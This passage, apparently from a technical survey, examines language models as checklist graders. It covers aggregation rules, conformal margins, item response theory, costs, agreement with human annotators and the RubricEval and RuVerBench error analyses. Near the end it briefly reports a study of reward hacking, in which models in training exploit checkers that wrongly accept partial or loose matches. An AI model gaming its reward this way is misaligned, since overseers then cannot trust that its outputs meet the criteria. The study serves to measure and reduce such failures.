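The drums claim gets "not enough information", the same result as with QA-NatVer's automaton, because it is unknown whether the man is indoors. If the evidence had placed him in a park, "indoors" would be refuted, and so would the whole claim.

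LOREN also has a version of the rule for probabilities:

P(claim supported) = the product of P(phrase supported) over all phrases

P(claim refuted) = 1 − the product of (1 − P(phrase refuted)) over all phrases

The remaining probability goes to "not enough information". Three phrases that are each supported with probability 0.9 give the claim only 0.73.

The rule also helped with training, because FEVER labels whole claims, not phrases. Chen and colleagues trained LOREN so that combining its phrase verdicts with the rule would give the same result as its direct verdict on the claim. The combined verdicts were then right for 80% of claims, up from 52% without this training, compared with 81% for the direct verdicts. On 100 refuted claims, LOREN found the false phrases with precision and recall of about 76%.

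Accurate combined verdicts can be misleading, because the verdicts on individual phrases may still be poor. One variant gave every phrase in a claim the same verdict, so it could not locate a fault, and its precision in finding false phrases fell to 34%. Its combined verdicts were still right for 81% of claims, slightly more often than before.

### Five criteria that must all pass

Suppose a text must meet five criteria, the checker's TPR is 0.95 on each, and its errors are independent. A fully sound text passes with probability

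0.95^5 ≈ 0.77.

The checker therefore rejects almost a quarter of sound texts, even though each of its verdicts on them is correct 95% of the time. With 20 criteria, only 36% of sound texts would pass.

A text with one fault passes if the checker misses the fault and approves the other four criteria:

0.95^4 × (1 − TNR).

A text with one fault has about a 0.16 chance of passing if the TNR is 0.80, and about a 0.61 chance if the TNR is 0.25, as in the 100-case example. If half of all texts are sound and half have one fault, 83% of the texts that pass are sound in the first case and 56% in the second. With a TNR of 0.25, the checker rejects many sound texts and still barely raises the share of sound texts above the original 50%.

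Errors on related criteria often coincide, which changes how many sound texts pass. With five criteria, the share that passes is 95% if all the false "no" verdicts fall on the same texts, 75% if no two fall on the same text, and somewhere in between otherwise.

Correlated errors do more harm when a text has several faults. With a TNR of 0.80 and independent errors, the checker misses both of two faults 4% of the time. If missing one always means missing the other, it misses both 20% of the time. Correlated errors let more sound texts through, but they also remove much of the benefit of having several chances to catch a bad one.

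### Why averages tolerate errors

Under the share-passed rule, a wrong verdict on one of five criteria moves the score by 20 points but does not reverse the whole decision. With a TPR of 0.95 and a TNR of 0.80, texts with no faults score 95% on average and texts with one fault score 80%. Over hundreds of texts, random errors mostly cancel out, so the averages can rank two systems correctly even when many individual scores are wrong.

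For a single text, correlation limits how much extra questions help. If p is the TPR and ρ is the correlation between errors on any two criteria, the variance of a sound text's score is

p(1 − p) / N × [1 + (N − 1)ρ].

If the errors are independent, going from 5 to 20 criteria halves the typical deviation, from about 10 points to 5. If the errors have a correlation of 0.3, it falls only from 14 points to 13.

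Averaging cannot remove an error that all the verdicts share. In *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (2026), combining the marks of three models brought only modest gains, and the marks were still too low with every combination.

Averages also hide individual faults, and so does relaxing the strict rule. If a text may fail one of its five criteria, 98% of sound texts pass instead of 77%. But at a TNR of 0.80, the share of texts with one fault that pass also rises, from 16% to 85%. It is usually better to keep a strict rule for the few essential criteria and average the rest.

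A strict rule can still work well as a training reward. In *AdvancedIF*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 4 Maverick to follow complex instructions and tested it on a benchmark that counts a response only if it meets every criterion. Before this training, the model scored 51.4%. An all-or-nothing reward raised the score to 58.1%, and a reward based on the share of criteria passed raised it to 53.6%. The paper reports 55.7% for an equal mix of the two rewards, but its scores for the three categories average 52.8%. The all-or-nothing reward had an advantage because it matches how the benchmark is graded. It still did worse on multi-turn conversations, one of the three categories, scoring 56.4% against 64.4% for the share-based reward.

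### RocketEval: learning the weights

If people have already rated some texts, a program can learn from those ratings how much weight to give the answer to each question. *Aggregating LLM-Based Weak Verifiers for Spatial Layout Generation* (2026) uses logistic regression to weight several checkers in this way. Unlike a majority vote, which counts all checkers equally, this gives more weight to those that are more accurate on labelled examples.

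*RocketEval* (Wei, Wen and colleagues, 2025) learns weights for individual questions. GPT-4o writes five to ten questions for each task, and a small model answers each one in a separate request. Each question's score comes from the small model's probabilities of "yes" and "no", and the basic result is the mean of these scores.

For the reweighted result, Wei and colleagues fit a set of decision trees for each task to predict existing ratings from the question scores. They then mix the two:

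final score = (1 − α) × mean + α × predicted rating.

The value of α is high when the existing ratings for a task are spread evenly over the scale and low when they bunch together, because the trees learn little from similar ratings. In a task about a pressurised cylinder, equal weighting would give each of the seven questions a weight of 0.14. The fitted weight was 0.30 for the question about radial stress, which later steps depend on, and 0.07 for the question about halving the diameter to get the radius.

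The table shows how well different checkers ranked 12 models on 1,024 real user requests. The figures are rank correlations with a ranking based on human votes.

| Checker | One overall grade | Mean of checklist | Reweighted checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Nemo | 0.956 | 0.986 | 0.986 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.818 | 0.965 | 0.965 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.517 | 0.923 | 0.944 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.035 | 0.622 | 0.825 |
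| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.133 | −0.357 | 0.846 |

With the checklist, Gemma-2-2B, a very small model, came close to the 0.979 that GPT-4o scored when giving a single grade. Evaluating 1,000 sets of responses would cost about $28 with Gemma and $3,400 with GPT-4o. Gemma's improvement came entirely from the checklist and not from reweighting, which helped the worst checkers most. Llama-3.2-1B's answers ranked the models in roughly reverse order, but a fitted model can presumably still use them, because a "no" that tends to go with good responses is informative.

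Reweighting was less useful for individual comparisons. On pairs of responses from MT-Bench, it lowered agreement with human judgements for 8 of 13 small checkers. Gemma agreed with people on 58% of the pairs, while people agreed with each other on 65%. Guessing would give 33%, because ties counted as a third outcome. A checker this unreliable on single pairs can still rank 12 models almost perfectly, because each model's rank depends on about a thousand requests.

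### Predictions with a margin of error

A fitted model can also estimate how uncertain its score is. For *Towards a Reliable and Practical Eval Pipeline*, four recent models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, each answered checklists about the SummEval summaries five times. Gradient-boosted decision trees, a series of small trees that each correct the errors of the ones before, then learned to predict the average human rating from the yes/no answers.

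The fitted predictions were closest to the human ratings on all four qualities. For coherence, the plain share of "yes" answers was less accurate than asking for one overall score. Agreement between the four checkers rose from 0.84 to 0.96, where 1 means identical scores, and stayed high for a checker whose answers were not used to fit the trees. Part of this rise is automatic, because trees that predicted the same rating for every summary would score 1, but such trees would not have become more accurate, as the fitted ones did.

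The margin of error comes from *conformal prediction*. The pipeline sets aside 10% of the summaries, measures how far its predictions are from the human ratings, and finds the margin that would have covered 90% of the misses. It then puts that margin around each new prediction, widening it for unusual patterns of answers. When the researchers flipped 20% to 60% of the answers at random, the margins widened, as they should.

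Suppose a company releases a feature only if its summaries score at least 4 out of 5 for coherence. If the predicted score is 4.3 with an interval from 3.8 to 4.8, a person should review the case because the interval extends below 4. The 90% coverage holds on average for texts like those used to set the margin, so an interval learned on news summaries may be far too narrow for medical notes. The researchers have tested the pipeline only on SummEval.

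### Putting scores on one scale

Meeting four of five hard criteria is a greater achievement than meeting four of five easy ones, but both give a share of 80%. *Item response theory*, which psychologists developed for exams, accounts for this by estimating the difficulty of each question along with the ability of each test-taker. Here the texts take the test, and the probability of a "yes" is

P(yes) = 1 / (1 + e^(−γ(θ − β))).

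θ is the quality of the text, and β is the difficulty of the criterion, the quality at which "yes" and "no" are equally likely. γ is its discrimination, which determines how sharply the chance of a "yes" rises with quality.

*Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (Schmidt, Crisostomi and colleagues, 2026) uses this model to score search results. The table's last column applies the paper's estimates to a document of quality 0.71.

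| Criterion | Difficulty | Chance of "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| Is it on the topic of the query? | −2.57 | 98% |
| Does it contain useful information? | −2.00 | 95% |
| Does it discuss the particular thing asked about? | −0.25 | 71% |
| Does it answer the question directly? | 0.71 | 50% |
| Does it treat the topic in depth? | 4.12 | 9% |

Five yes/no answers leave many documents tied, so the checker first compares the documents for each query in groups of ten. This gives a fine ordering, but the comparison scores mean nothing outside that query, because the best of a poor set can score as high as the best of a good one. The checker then answers the five questions about each document. Since the questions are the same for every query, the answers show how far to shift and stretch each query's comparison scores to fit a common scale:

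θ = τ × comparison score + α,

where τ and α are specific to the query. (This α has nothing to do with the one in RocketEval.) The order of documents within a query never changes.

Schmidt and colleagues tested the result against grades from 46 people. The correlation between a query's average score and its average human grade rose from 0.538 to 0.795. The graders answered questions much like the five criteria, which probably helped the scores match their grades.

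The model assumes that the answers are independent once quality is taken into account. Answers to two criteria had an average correlation of 0.60, which fell to 0.123 after accounting for quality. Most of the correlation therefore arose because good documents meet most of the criteria, which is not an error. But the quality estimate comes from the same checker, so a mistake that affected all five answers would look like a real difference in quality.

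Item response theory can also supply training rewards. In *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026) base each response's reward on the quality estimate that best explains its pattern of verdicts, so two responses with the same point total can earn different rewards. A small Qwen model trained this way met 1.7 percentage points more of the criteria than one trained on the weighted sum of verdicts. Training this way with only the most informative half of the criteria worked about as well as training on the weighted sum of all of them. Each score comes from a single training run.

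The approach makes sense only if all the criteria reflect one underlying quality. It also measures how much a verdict reveals about that quality, not how much the criterion matters. If almost every response meets a safety requirement, the verdicts on it reveal little about the underlying quality, but failing it may be the most important fact about a response.

### When several small checks beat one large check

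In the five-criteria example, only one of the five questions can catch the fault. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, analyse a more favourable case, where every check has some chance of exposing a false claim. A language model defends the claim, and a person carries out the checks and accepts the claim only if they all pass.

Three numbers describe each check:

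- q is the highest probability that a false claim passes when the person carries out the check correctly.
- c is the lowest probability that the person carries it out correctly.
- a is the lowest probability that the model supplies adequate material when the claim is true.

In the worst case, a check carried out incorrectly always passes. After n checks with the same three numbers, the guarantees are:

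P(accept a false claim) ≤ [1 − c(1 − q)]^n

P(accept a true claim) ≥ (a × c)^n

More checks improve the first guarantee and weaken the second, because a true claim has to survive every one of them.

The worked example is a claim about the product of two large matrices. The person can check it exactly by multiplying the matrices, which takes a lot of work, or they can multiply both sides of the claimed equation by a random list of zeros and ones and compare the results. The second method takes much less work and detects a wrong product at least half the time. The targets are to accept at most 5% of false claims and at least 90% of true ones.

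| | One full multiplication | Five random checks |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of carrying out each check correctly | 93.8% | about 99.1% |
| False claims accepted | at most 6.2% | at most 3.3% |
| True claims accepted | at least 93.8% | at least 91.1% |

The full multiplication misses the first target, but the five random checks meet both targets with the same total effort. This advantage depends on how much harder the full multiplication is, and Zhang and colleagues assumed the difficulty figures rather than measuring them on people. If the full multiplication is half as demanding as they assumed, it meets both targets too.

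Random checks can also be too weak to be practical. If a conference schedule violates one of its 100 requirements and the person checks requirements at random, each check has only a 1% chance of picking the violated one. With c at 0.9, the person would need more than 300 passed checks to meet the 5% target.

A checklist could use the same principle by including several questions that can each expose the same serious fault. The calculation doesn't require independent errors, but each bound has to hold whatever happened in the earlier checks. This condition is hard for a language model to meet, because a model that has misread a passage once will probably misread it again. Its average TNR therefore can't simply be multiplied across questions about that passage.

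## What the checker gains and loses compared with human annotators

A language model can answer checklists much faster and more cheaply than people can answer the same ones, and it can check a whole dataset where people would check only a sample. The loss in quality is harder to measure, because many studies that compare checkers with people provide weaker evidence than their headline figures suggest.

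### Cost and speed

Grading in *DRBench Pro* cost $629. Each report has about 306 criteria, so this paid for roughly 700,000 verdicts at less than a tenth of a cent each. Rao and Callison-Burch paid $130 for 5,586 verdicts on research reports, or 2.3 cents each. Their framework sends the whole report again for every criterion, which probably explains much of the difference. The choice of model also affects the cost, as one of their two checkers cost about six times as much as the other.

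Expert time costs far more, but rates vary widely. The $16 per judgement in *JudgmentBench* is based on $1,000 an hour for lawyers from the study's partner firm and $125 an hour for the other annotators. *Metric Match* (2026) puts the cost of oncologists' time at up to $500 an hour, for tasks that can take several hours.

The saving is much smaller when the annotators are crowdworkers and the model is expensive. *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) compares the costs of labelling the opinions in a text. Labels from three crowdworkers cost about £0.41 per example in total. A self-hosted model would cost at most a quarter of a cent per example, but GPT-5.2 Pro would cost about $0.36, more than a single crowdworker's label.

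The gain in speed is more consistent. In a test reported in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, two language models each judged 406 HealthBench cases in under three minutes, and a cheaper "decision model" took five seconds. A person spending five minutes on each case would need about 34 hours. *The Human Side of ML Engineering* (2026) cites a clinical study in which a checker cut evaluation time by 96% compared with experts. It also cites a result from software engineering, where models could replace only 9% to 33% of the annotation effort without significantly changing agreement between raters, and even this required using the model's confidence to decide which cases to leave to people.

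These figures exclude the cost of writing the criteria. For *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (2026), 20 clinicians spent 919 hours producing 3,108 checklists, at about $29.50 each, while a model wrote checklists for 2 cents each. An expert's checklist can still be affordable if it is used often enough, since $29.50 spread over 1,000 responses adds about 3 cents to each.

### Checking every text

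In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when a prompt leaves out a requirement, for example that a travel assistant should mention visa rules. They collected 42,000 outputs from seven models and used GPT-4.1 mini to check each one against 20 requirements, making 840,000 checks in total. At one minute per check, a person would need 14,000 hours, or about seven working years.

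Checking everything matters most for rare failures. If a share p of outputs contains a certain failure, the number of outputs N that someone must read to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once is

N = log(0.05) / log(1 − p).

Suppose a requirement applies to 20% of outputs and the model violates it in half of those, so 10% of all outputs contain a violation. A reader who notices every violation needs 29 outputs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. If only 1% of outputs contain a violation, the reader needs 299. At that rate, a checker that catches a quarter of violations (a TNR of 25%) needs about 1,200, provided its misses are random, but it can read that many cheaply. A large volume of text can therefore make up for a poor TNR when the aim is to find an example of a failure, but not when the aim is to measure how common the failure is.

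Verdicts on separate criteria are also easier to trace than an overall score. Each criterion in *DRBench Pro* comes from one link between two Wikipedia topics, and the benchmark keeps the passages that support it. From a "no", a reader can therefore tell which connection the report missed and look up the relevant passages. Human verdicts on the same checklist would be just as traceable, but few projects could afford to have people answer 306 questions about every report.

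### Agreement on prompt requirements

To test their checkers, Yang and colleagues had one annotator review 1,095 results, and the annotator agreed with 95.6% of them. The sample included up to ten passes and ten failures for each requirement, so a checker that approved everything could not score well.

Three features of the design make the figure look better than it would in ordinary use. First, Yang and colleagues had tuned the checkers on separate examples until their labels agreed well with people's. Second, the annotator compared the checker's label with their own judgement, and seeing the label may have influenced that judgement. Third, the checkers had to pass an output when a requirement didn't apply to it, as with a visa warning for a domestic trip, so some passes were probably easy.

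Yang and colleagues chose cases by the checker's verdict, so the 95.6% measures how often a "pass" or "fail" is right, not how many of the real failures the checker finds. Suppose a checker passes 900 of 1,000 outputs and fails 100, and is right 95.6% of the time in both groups. It has then wrongly passed about 40 outputs and correctly failed about 96, so it found only about 71% of the 136 real failures.

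### Explanations of software failures

Porbeck, Adriano and Giese (2026), in *From Program Slices to Causal Clarity*, tested checkers on explanations of why a program failed. Twelve participants, mostly graduate students in computer science, read 24 explanations of eight bugs and a short description of each bug's real cause. They passed or failed each explanation on four criteria, and three language models did the same. The table shows averages for the three models, with agreement measured against individual participants' verdicts.

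| Criterion | Passed by people | Passed by checkers | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifies the problem | 91% | 92% | 86% |
| Explains the causal chain clearly | 78% | 93% | 74% |
| Suggests usable next steps | 90% | 96% | 88% |
| Is brief | 58% | 90% | 58% |

Porbeck and colleagues conclude that the checkers can reliably replace people on the first three criteria but not on brevity. They found that the checkers passed explanations more often than people did, especially on brevity.

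The agreement on the first three criteria is weaker evidence than it looks. A program that passed every explanation would agree with the participants 91%, 78% and 90% of the time, slightly more often than the checkers did. One model, Grok 4.1 Fast, did pass every explanation for usable next steps, which is why its agreement on that criterion was 90%. The study's consistency figures also imply that at least half of the participants passed every one of the 24 explanations on each of these three criteria. The test therefore included no explanation that most participants failed, so it can't show whether the checkers would catch a bad one.

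Explanations with higher scores went with more successful repairs, which is some evidence that the scores are meaningful. When each model received three kinds of debugging information, such as the code and the failing test, DeepSeek V3.2 fixed the bug in 89% of attempts with the highest-scoring quarter of explanations and 34% with the lowest-scoring quarter. The rates were 71% and 38% for Grok 4.1 Fast, and 58% and 35% for GPT-5 mini. But the kinds of information varied between attempts, and information that improves an explanation may also make the bug easier to fix. The scores also included two automatic criteria, for readability and references to the code. The repair results therefore support the scoring method as a whole more than the checkers' individual verdicts.

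### Replacing two rounds of expert annotation

*EVADE* (Zuo, Plank and Peng, 2025) used language models to do the whole of an annotation task that had previously needed experts, which was finding wrong labels in a collection of 500 natural language inference (NLI) items. Each item is labelled according to whether a claim follows from a text, contradicts it or does neither. More than one label can be right, so disagreement alone doesn't show that a label is wrong. In the original project, four experts chose labels and explained their choices. They later reviewed everyone's labels and explanations, and a label counted as an error if the person who had chosen it no longer accepted their own reasons for it.

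In EVADE, a language model writes explanations for every possible label, then gives each explanation a validity score between 0 and 1. A threshold turns the score into a yes or no, and a label counts as an error if none of its explanations passes. Zuo and colleagues tested four open models from 2024.

The second step is essential because the models will justify almost any label. Three of the four models wrote explanations for all three labels on every item, while the experts had supported an average of 1.76 labels per item. The models' scores were also generous when they rated one explanation at a time, averaging between 0.71 and 0.85, but fell when the models were shown competing explanations for the same item.

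The models' scores were poor at locating the errors the experts had found. Of the 100 labels each model rated as most suspicious, between 12 and 31 were real errors, depending on the model and the prompt. A random 100 would include about 15. The best combination was Llama 3.3 70B shown the explanations from all four models, and its top 100 included only 24% of all the errors.

The language models did better when Zuo and colleagues used their verdicts to clean training data. The team trained two small models to predict how 100 crowdworkers would label other items. Removing the errors experts had found slightly lowered the small models' F1 scores, but removing the errors the language models had found raised them in all 24 comparisons. However, in 23 of the 24, this cleaning moved the predicted shares of people choosing each label further from the real shares. The result is encouraging for data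 cleaning, but it doesn't show that the language models recognise errors as well as experts do.

EVADE still needed people. Zuo and colleagues chose the thresholds by comparing the results with human labels and removed 60 defective explanations by hand.

Older comparisons are now mainly of historical interest. In *Generating Zero-shot Abstractive Explanations for Rumour Verification* (Bilal, Nakov and colleagues, 2024), GPT-3.5 judged whether explanations about rumours were informative. It agreed with human annotators 69% of the time, while the two annotators agreed with each other 82% of the time.

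### Calling a verdict "reasonable"

*A Tale of Two Graphs* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest agreement figure, but from a different kind of test. A language model scored research reports on 254 criteria in ten cases. Five annotators read the reports, saw the model's score and reasoning for each criterion, and marked the score and reasoning as "reasonable" or "unreasonable". They chose "reasonable" in 97.5% of their 1,270 judgements, and all five endorsed the model on 88.6% of the criteria.

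This is weaker evidence than independent labelling, partly because the annotators saw the model's answer first. A fluent argument for a score draws attention to the passages that support it, and an annotator who starts without it may notice a passage the model overlooked.

"Reasonable" is also a lower standard than "correct". Suppose a report mentions a risk in half a sentence, and the criterion asks whether it discusses the risk. An annotator might answer "no" but still find the checker's "yes" reasonable. If a fifth of the criteria are like this, the checker could disagree with the annotator on all of them and still earn 100% approval. High agreement among the five annotators doesn't rule this out, because it shows only that they found the same scores acceptable.

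We also can't calculate a TPR or TNR from such a test, because nobody recorded the right answers. To make the test more informative, one could reverse some of the scores, attach equally fluent reasoning, and count how many the annotators reject. If they approved most of the reversed scores too, the 97.5% approval rate would mean very little.

The annotators for *DRBench Pro* worked without seeing the checker's verdicts. On 3,695 pairs of a report and a criterion, the checker reached a macro-F1 of 0.893 against their labels. This is lower than 97.5% but much stronger evidence, because the annotators judged independently and macro-F1 gives the rarer verdicts the same weight as the common ones.

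### Repeatable but wrong

The repeatability of a checker's verdicts, often listed among its advantages, varies between models. Porbeck and colleagues had each model judge every explanation 12 times. DeepSeek V3.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast gave the same verdict all 12 times for at least 83% of the explanations on every criterion, but GPT-5 mini did so for only 33% to 38%. GPT-5 mini's inconsistencies were usually small, with about 11 of its 12 verdicts agreeing on average, but the same text could still pass on one run and fail on another.

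A consistent checker can make the same mistake every time. Tiwari compared two small models with nine human annotators, and the more consistent model, LLaMA-3-8B, was the less accurate. Its scores were on average 23 points too high on a scale from 0 to 100, compared with 9.5 points for Qwen2.5-7B. On mathematics, LLaMA's scores had almost no correlation with the human ones (0.03).

Subtracting 23 points from every score would correct LLaMA's average but would not help distinguish good answers from bad ones. Running the model more often would not help either, because the runs hardly differ. Both models are old and small, and the responses came from a very weak model, so the size of these errors is weak evidence about current checkers. But the same mistake would be just as easy to miss in a stronger model, because repeating a question reveals only errors that vary between runs.

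### Criteria on which people disagree

For some criteria, there is no single human answer to measure a checker against. In the study by Porbeck and colleagues, the 12 participants never agreed unanimously on whether an explanation was brief, and they rated brevity as the hardest criterion to judge. Giving the majority verdict on each of the 24 explanations would have matched only 67% of the individual verdicts, so the checkers' 58% is closer to the best possible result than it seems.

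Grok 4.1 Fast passed 99% of the explanations on brevity and rarely changed its verdict. This consistency shows only that the model, with this prompt, counts explanations of that length as brief, and they may still be too long.

In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) examine what happens when annotators must answer yes or no. Annotators may disagree because they interpret the question differently, because their attention slips, or because they find both answers reasonable and have to pick one. A reference label based on the majority answer shows neither the disagreement nor the reasons for it.

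The last cause is the easiest to overlook. If f is the chance that someone who accepts both answers picks "yes", then, leaving aside slips of attention,

share answering "yes" = share accepting only "yes" + f × share accepting both.

Suppose people judge whether two explanations are brief, and f is one half.

| | Accept only "yes" | Accept only "no" | Accept both | Answer "yes" when they must choose |
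|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation A | 60% | 40% | 0% | 60% |
| Explanation B | 20% | 0% | 80% | 60% |

Explanations A and B have identical recorded answers, and both get the reference label "yes". But a checker that answers "no" contradicts 60% of the people on explanation A and only 20% on explanation B. A checker that answers "yes" contradicts 40% on explanation A and nobody on explanation B. An ordinary accuracy test scores both cases the same way.

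Choosing a checker by its agreement with human annotators can lead to the wrong choice when the judgements are ambiguous. People who are unsure whether a comment is toxic may tend to answer "no", while a checker that recognises the same ambiguity may tend to answer "yes". The checker then gets a lower score because of how it breaks ties, even if it understands the comments well. Guerdan and colleagues compared five commercial models on rating the toxicity of texts. The model that scored best on the usual agreement measures performed 34% worse than the one they selected after accounting for ambiguity.

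One remedy is to let people and checkers select every answer they consider reasonable, instead of forcing them to choose one. A third option, "maybe", works equally well if the instructions reserve it for cases where both "yes" and "no" are reasonable. This differs from "cannot assess", which means the evidence is missing. The user can then decide how much disagreement to tolerate, for example by hiding a comment if at least 30% of people could reasonably call it toxic. However, most existing test sets contain only forced answers, so someone has to collect new labels.

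For a criterion such as brevity, setting a word limit may be simpler, because people then have to settle their disagreement only once, when they choose the limit.

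## Which criteria the checker gets wrong

A checker's average score can hide large differences between criteria. Most checkers can tell whether a report has the required structure, but many struggle to tell whether a coding agent obeyed a project rule over dozens of steps. RubricEval and RuVerBench, the 2026 test sets used in several of the prompt experiments, measure these differences. Their main results look contradictory. OpenAI's GPT-4o does little better than guessing on half of RubricEval, while the best checkers on RuVerBench score about as well as people.

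### RubricEval: criteria that models dispute

Pan and colleagues started with 4,273 instructions and 20,685 criteria from existing benchmarks, all written or verified by people. Nine open models, most of them small, wrote the responses. Pan and colleagues left these responses unaltered, so the failures are ones that models really make.

They kept only criteria on which four models (GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2) had disagreed. The 2,034 cases on which the four agreed in a second round form the easy set. For the others, two reasoning models, OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1, read the four models' reasons and gave their own verdicts. The 1,452 cases on which these two agreed form the hard set, and they discarded the rest.

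To check the labels, two people judged 160 of the 3,486 cases and settled their disagreements. Their final judgements matched the labels in 85.0% of these cases (kappa 0.702), so a checker that always agreed with them would score only about 85% on this test.

The table shows the balanced accuracy, in percent, of six of the twelve checkers on the hard set. The four types of instruction are single requests with several constraints; requests with a logical structure, such as "if the text is long, summarise it, otherwise translate it"; conversations with several turns; and system prompts that set rules for a whole conversation.

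| Checker | Constraints | Logical structure | Several turns | System prompt | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 87.4 | 81.0 | 88.5 | 82.4 | 84.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 81.6 | 83.9 | 87.8 | 78.9 | 83.0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 80.0 | 61.8 | 82.3 | 79.4 | 75.9 |
| GPT-5.1 | 71.9 | 74.9 | 72.3 | 70.0 | 72.3 |
| GPT-4o | 48.5 | 68.0 | 57.9 | 49.5 | 56.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 58.7 | 52.0 | 59.8 | 52.1 | 55.7 |

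On the easy set, GPT-4o scored 84.4%, so it lost 28 points on the hard one.

These low scores partly reflect how the cases were chosen. The four selecting models still disagreed on every hard case in their second round, so at least one was wrong each time and their average accuracy in that round can't have been above 75%, however good they are on ordinary criteria. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was one of the four, which helps explain why it came last in the table. GPT-4o wasn't, but it is of similar age and probably gets many of the same cases wrong. The hard set also contains only 7% of the criteria that Pan and colleagues started with, so a checker can get half of it wrong and still do well on everyday instructions.

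The score for o3, by contrast, is probably too high. Because o3 helped to label every hard case, its score partly measures agreement with its own earlier verdicts, as GPT-4.1's does on the easy set. DeepSeek-R1 had the same advantage but scored only 73.6%. Gemini 3 Pro's 83.0% is the best result from a model that took no part in the labelling.

Pan and colleagues conclude that instructions with a logical structure are the hardest to check. This is plausible, since the checker first has to work out which branch applies, but the evidence is mixed. Their conclusion rests on macro-F1, which was lowest on these instructions for nine of the twelve checkers. But macro-F1 depends on the mix of met and unmet criteria, and by balanced accuracy these instructions were the hardest type for five checkers and the easiest for four. The hard set also has only 110 such cases. The result for conversations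 is more consistent, as they were the easiest type for eight of the twelve checkers.

A checker's accuracy also depends on the kind of criterion. Pan and colleagues sorted the criteria into 13 kinds and compared four checkers on them. All four had more trouble judging whether a response has the required format, or stays in a role such as that of a painfully shy eleven-year-old girl, than they had with related criteria. These two problems probably need different remedies, because a program can often verify a format, but people may not agree on what counts as painfully shy. Other weaknesses were specific to one model. For example, GPT-4o was right 61% of the time about whether items were in the right order, while GPT-OSS-120B was right 95% of the time.

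### RuVerBench: research reports and coding records

Peng and colleagues had people label all 2,458 cases in RuVerBench, of which 1,615 concern research reports and 843 concern coding records. They took the criteria from four existing benchmarks and removed about 6% of them as ambiguous or impossible to verify, such as a demand for "the most up-to-date information" with no date to measure it against.

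Four professional annotation teams competed to label the reports and five to label the coding records, and the most accurate team in each pilot test got the work. A second group, inside the research team, labelled everything again without seeing the first labels. The two sets agreed on 90.4% of the cases (a kappa of 0.808), and Peng and colleagues went back to the evidence to settle the rest. The labelling took 500 person-hours, or about 12 minutes per case, which they value at about $10.

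The best checker on research reports was Gemini 3.1 Pro, with a balanced accuracy of 94.7%, compared with a human reference score of 94.49%. On coding records it was GPT-5.4, with 89.4% compared with 90.50%. The best checkers therefore appear to match people on reports and fall just short of them on code.

However, both human scores are averages of two groups. On coding records, the hired team scored 94.8% and the internal group 86.2%, so GPT-5.4 was better than the internal group but more than five points worse than the hired team. The human scores are also somewhat inflated, for much the same reason as o3's score on RubricEval. Where the two groups agreed, their shared answer became the reference label, so neither could be marked wrong.

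The next table shows balanced accuracy by category, in percent. The medians are calculated from the published scores of all 18 checkers.

| Category | What the criterion is about | Median | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports: format | structure and presentation | 94 | 95.6 | 95.1 |
| Reports: numbers | dates, counts and limits | 91 | 93.8 | 93.3 |
| Reports: facts | claims and evidence | 89 | 93.8 | 91.0 |
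| Reports: logic | reasoning and conditions | 87 | 95.7 | 86.4 |
| Coding: task | the change the user asked for | 81 | 84.7 | 86.4 |
| Coding: planning | keeping track of progress | 81 | 83.7 | 92.6 |
| Coding: tools | correct use of tools | 76 | 90.3 | 89.7 |
| Coding: rules | system and project rules | 76 | 87.3 | 88.9 |

Checkers do worst on logic and facts when judging reports, and on tools and rules when judging coding records. To check tool use, a checker has to compare each call with the tool's specification and then with what the tool returned, and smaller models do this badly. GPT-OSS-20B scored 59.2% on tool use, not far above guessing.

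The leading models don't follow the general pattern. Among the coding categories, Gemini 3.1 Pro did best on tools and worst on planning, while Claude Opus 4.7 did worst on tools, with 81.8%. Some of these differences may be noise, because the tools category has only about 92 cases, of which perhaps 16 are unmet.

### Accepting part of the evidence

Peng and colleagues read the leading models' wrong verdicts and found two main kinds of error. In one, the checker finds only some of the required evidence but treats the whole criterion as met.

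In one case, a report had to include a table row giving a particular study's title, the result of a statistical test and a point about industry diversification. The row instead gave the market, the period and the main conclusion. Qwen3.5-27B marked the criterion as met, apparently because the row was there and full of relevant information. In another case, a report could use only information from 2019 to 2023. Gemini 3.1 Pro accepted the report's stated time frame and missed the older evidence in the text.

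The human annotators had explicit instructions not to accept a related topic when a required number, comparison or step was missing, and not to treat an agent's plan to do something as evidence that it had done it. Checkers could follow the same rules, though stricter wording had uneven effects in the prompt experiments described earlier.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* provides a much larger collection of such errors. It studies models in training whose reward depended on a checker. It counts a "met" verdict as wrong if three stronger models all rejected it, and sorts 53,447 of these wrong verdicts by cause. The examples in the table use the bridge explanation.

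| Cause | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Only part of the criterion is met | 36.0% | The text must say who counted the cars and where, but says only who |
| The checker fills in something unstated | 34.6% | The text must say that the count came after the opening, but leaves the reader to assume it |
| The match is too loose | 29.4% | The text must put the fall at 48%, but says that traffic improved a lot |

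GPT-4o mini, the weaker of the study's two checkers, made about seven times as many of these errors as GPT-OSS-120B, but the three causes accounted for nearly the same shares of each model's errors. A better checker seems to make the same kinds of error less often. These figures are limited because another model sorted the errors, no person labelled the cases, and a model in training may drift towards whatever its checker wrongly accepts. Still, a third of the errors involved a criterion that required two things when the text supplied only one, which is another reason to avoid criteria with two requirements.

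### Demanding more than the criterion says

The second kind of error is to add a requirement. One criterion in RuVerBench concerned filters on GitHub that catch output matching public code. The report described these filters, and the human label was "met". Claude Opus 4.7 answered "no" because the report didn't explicitly call the filters a necessary mitigation measure, although the criterion didn't require that wording.

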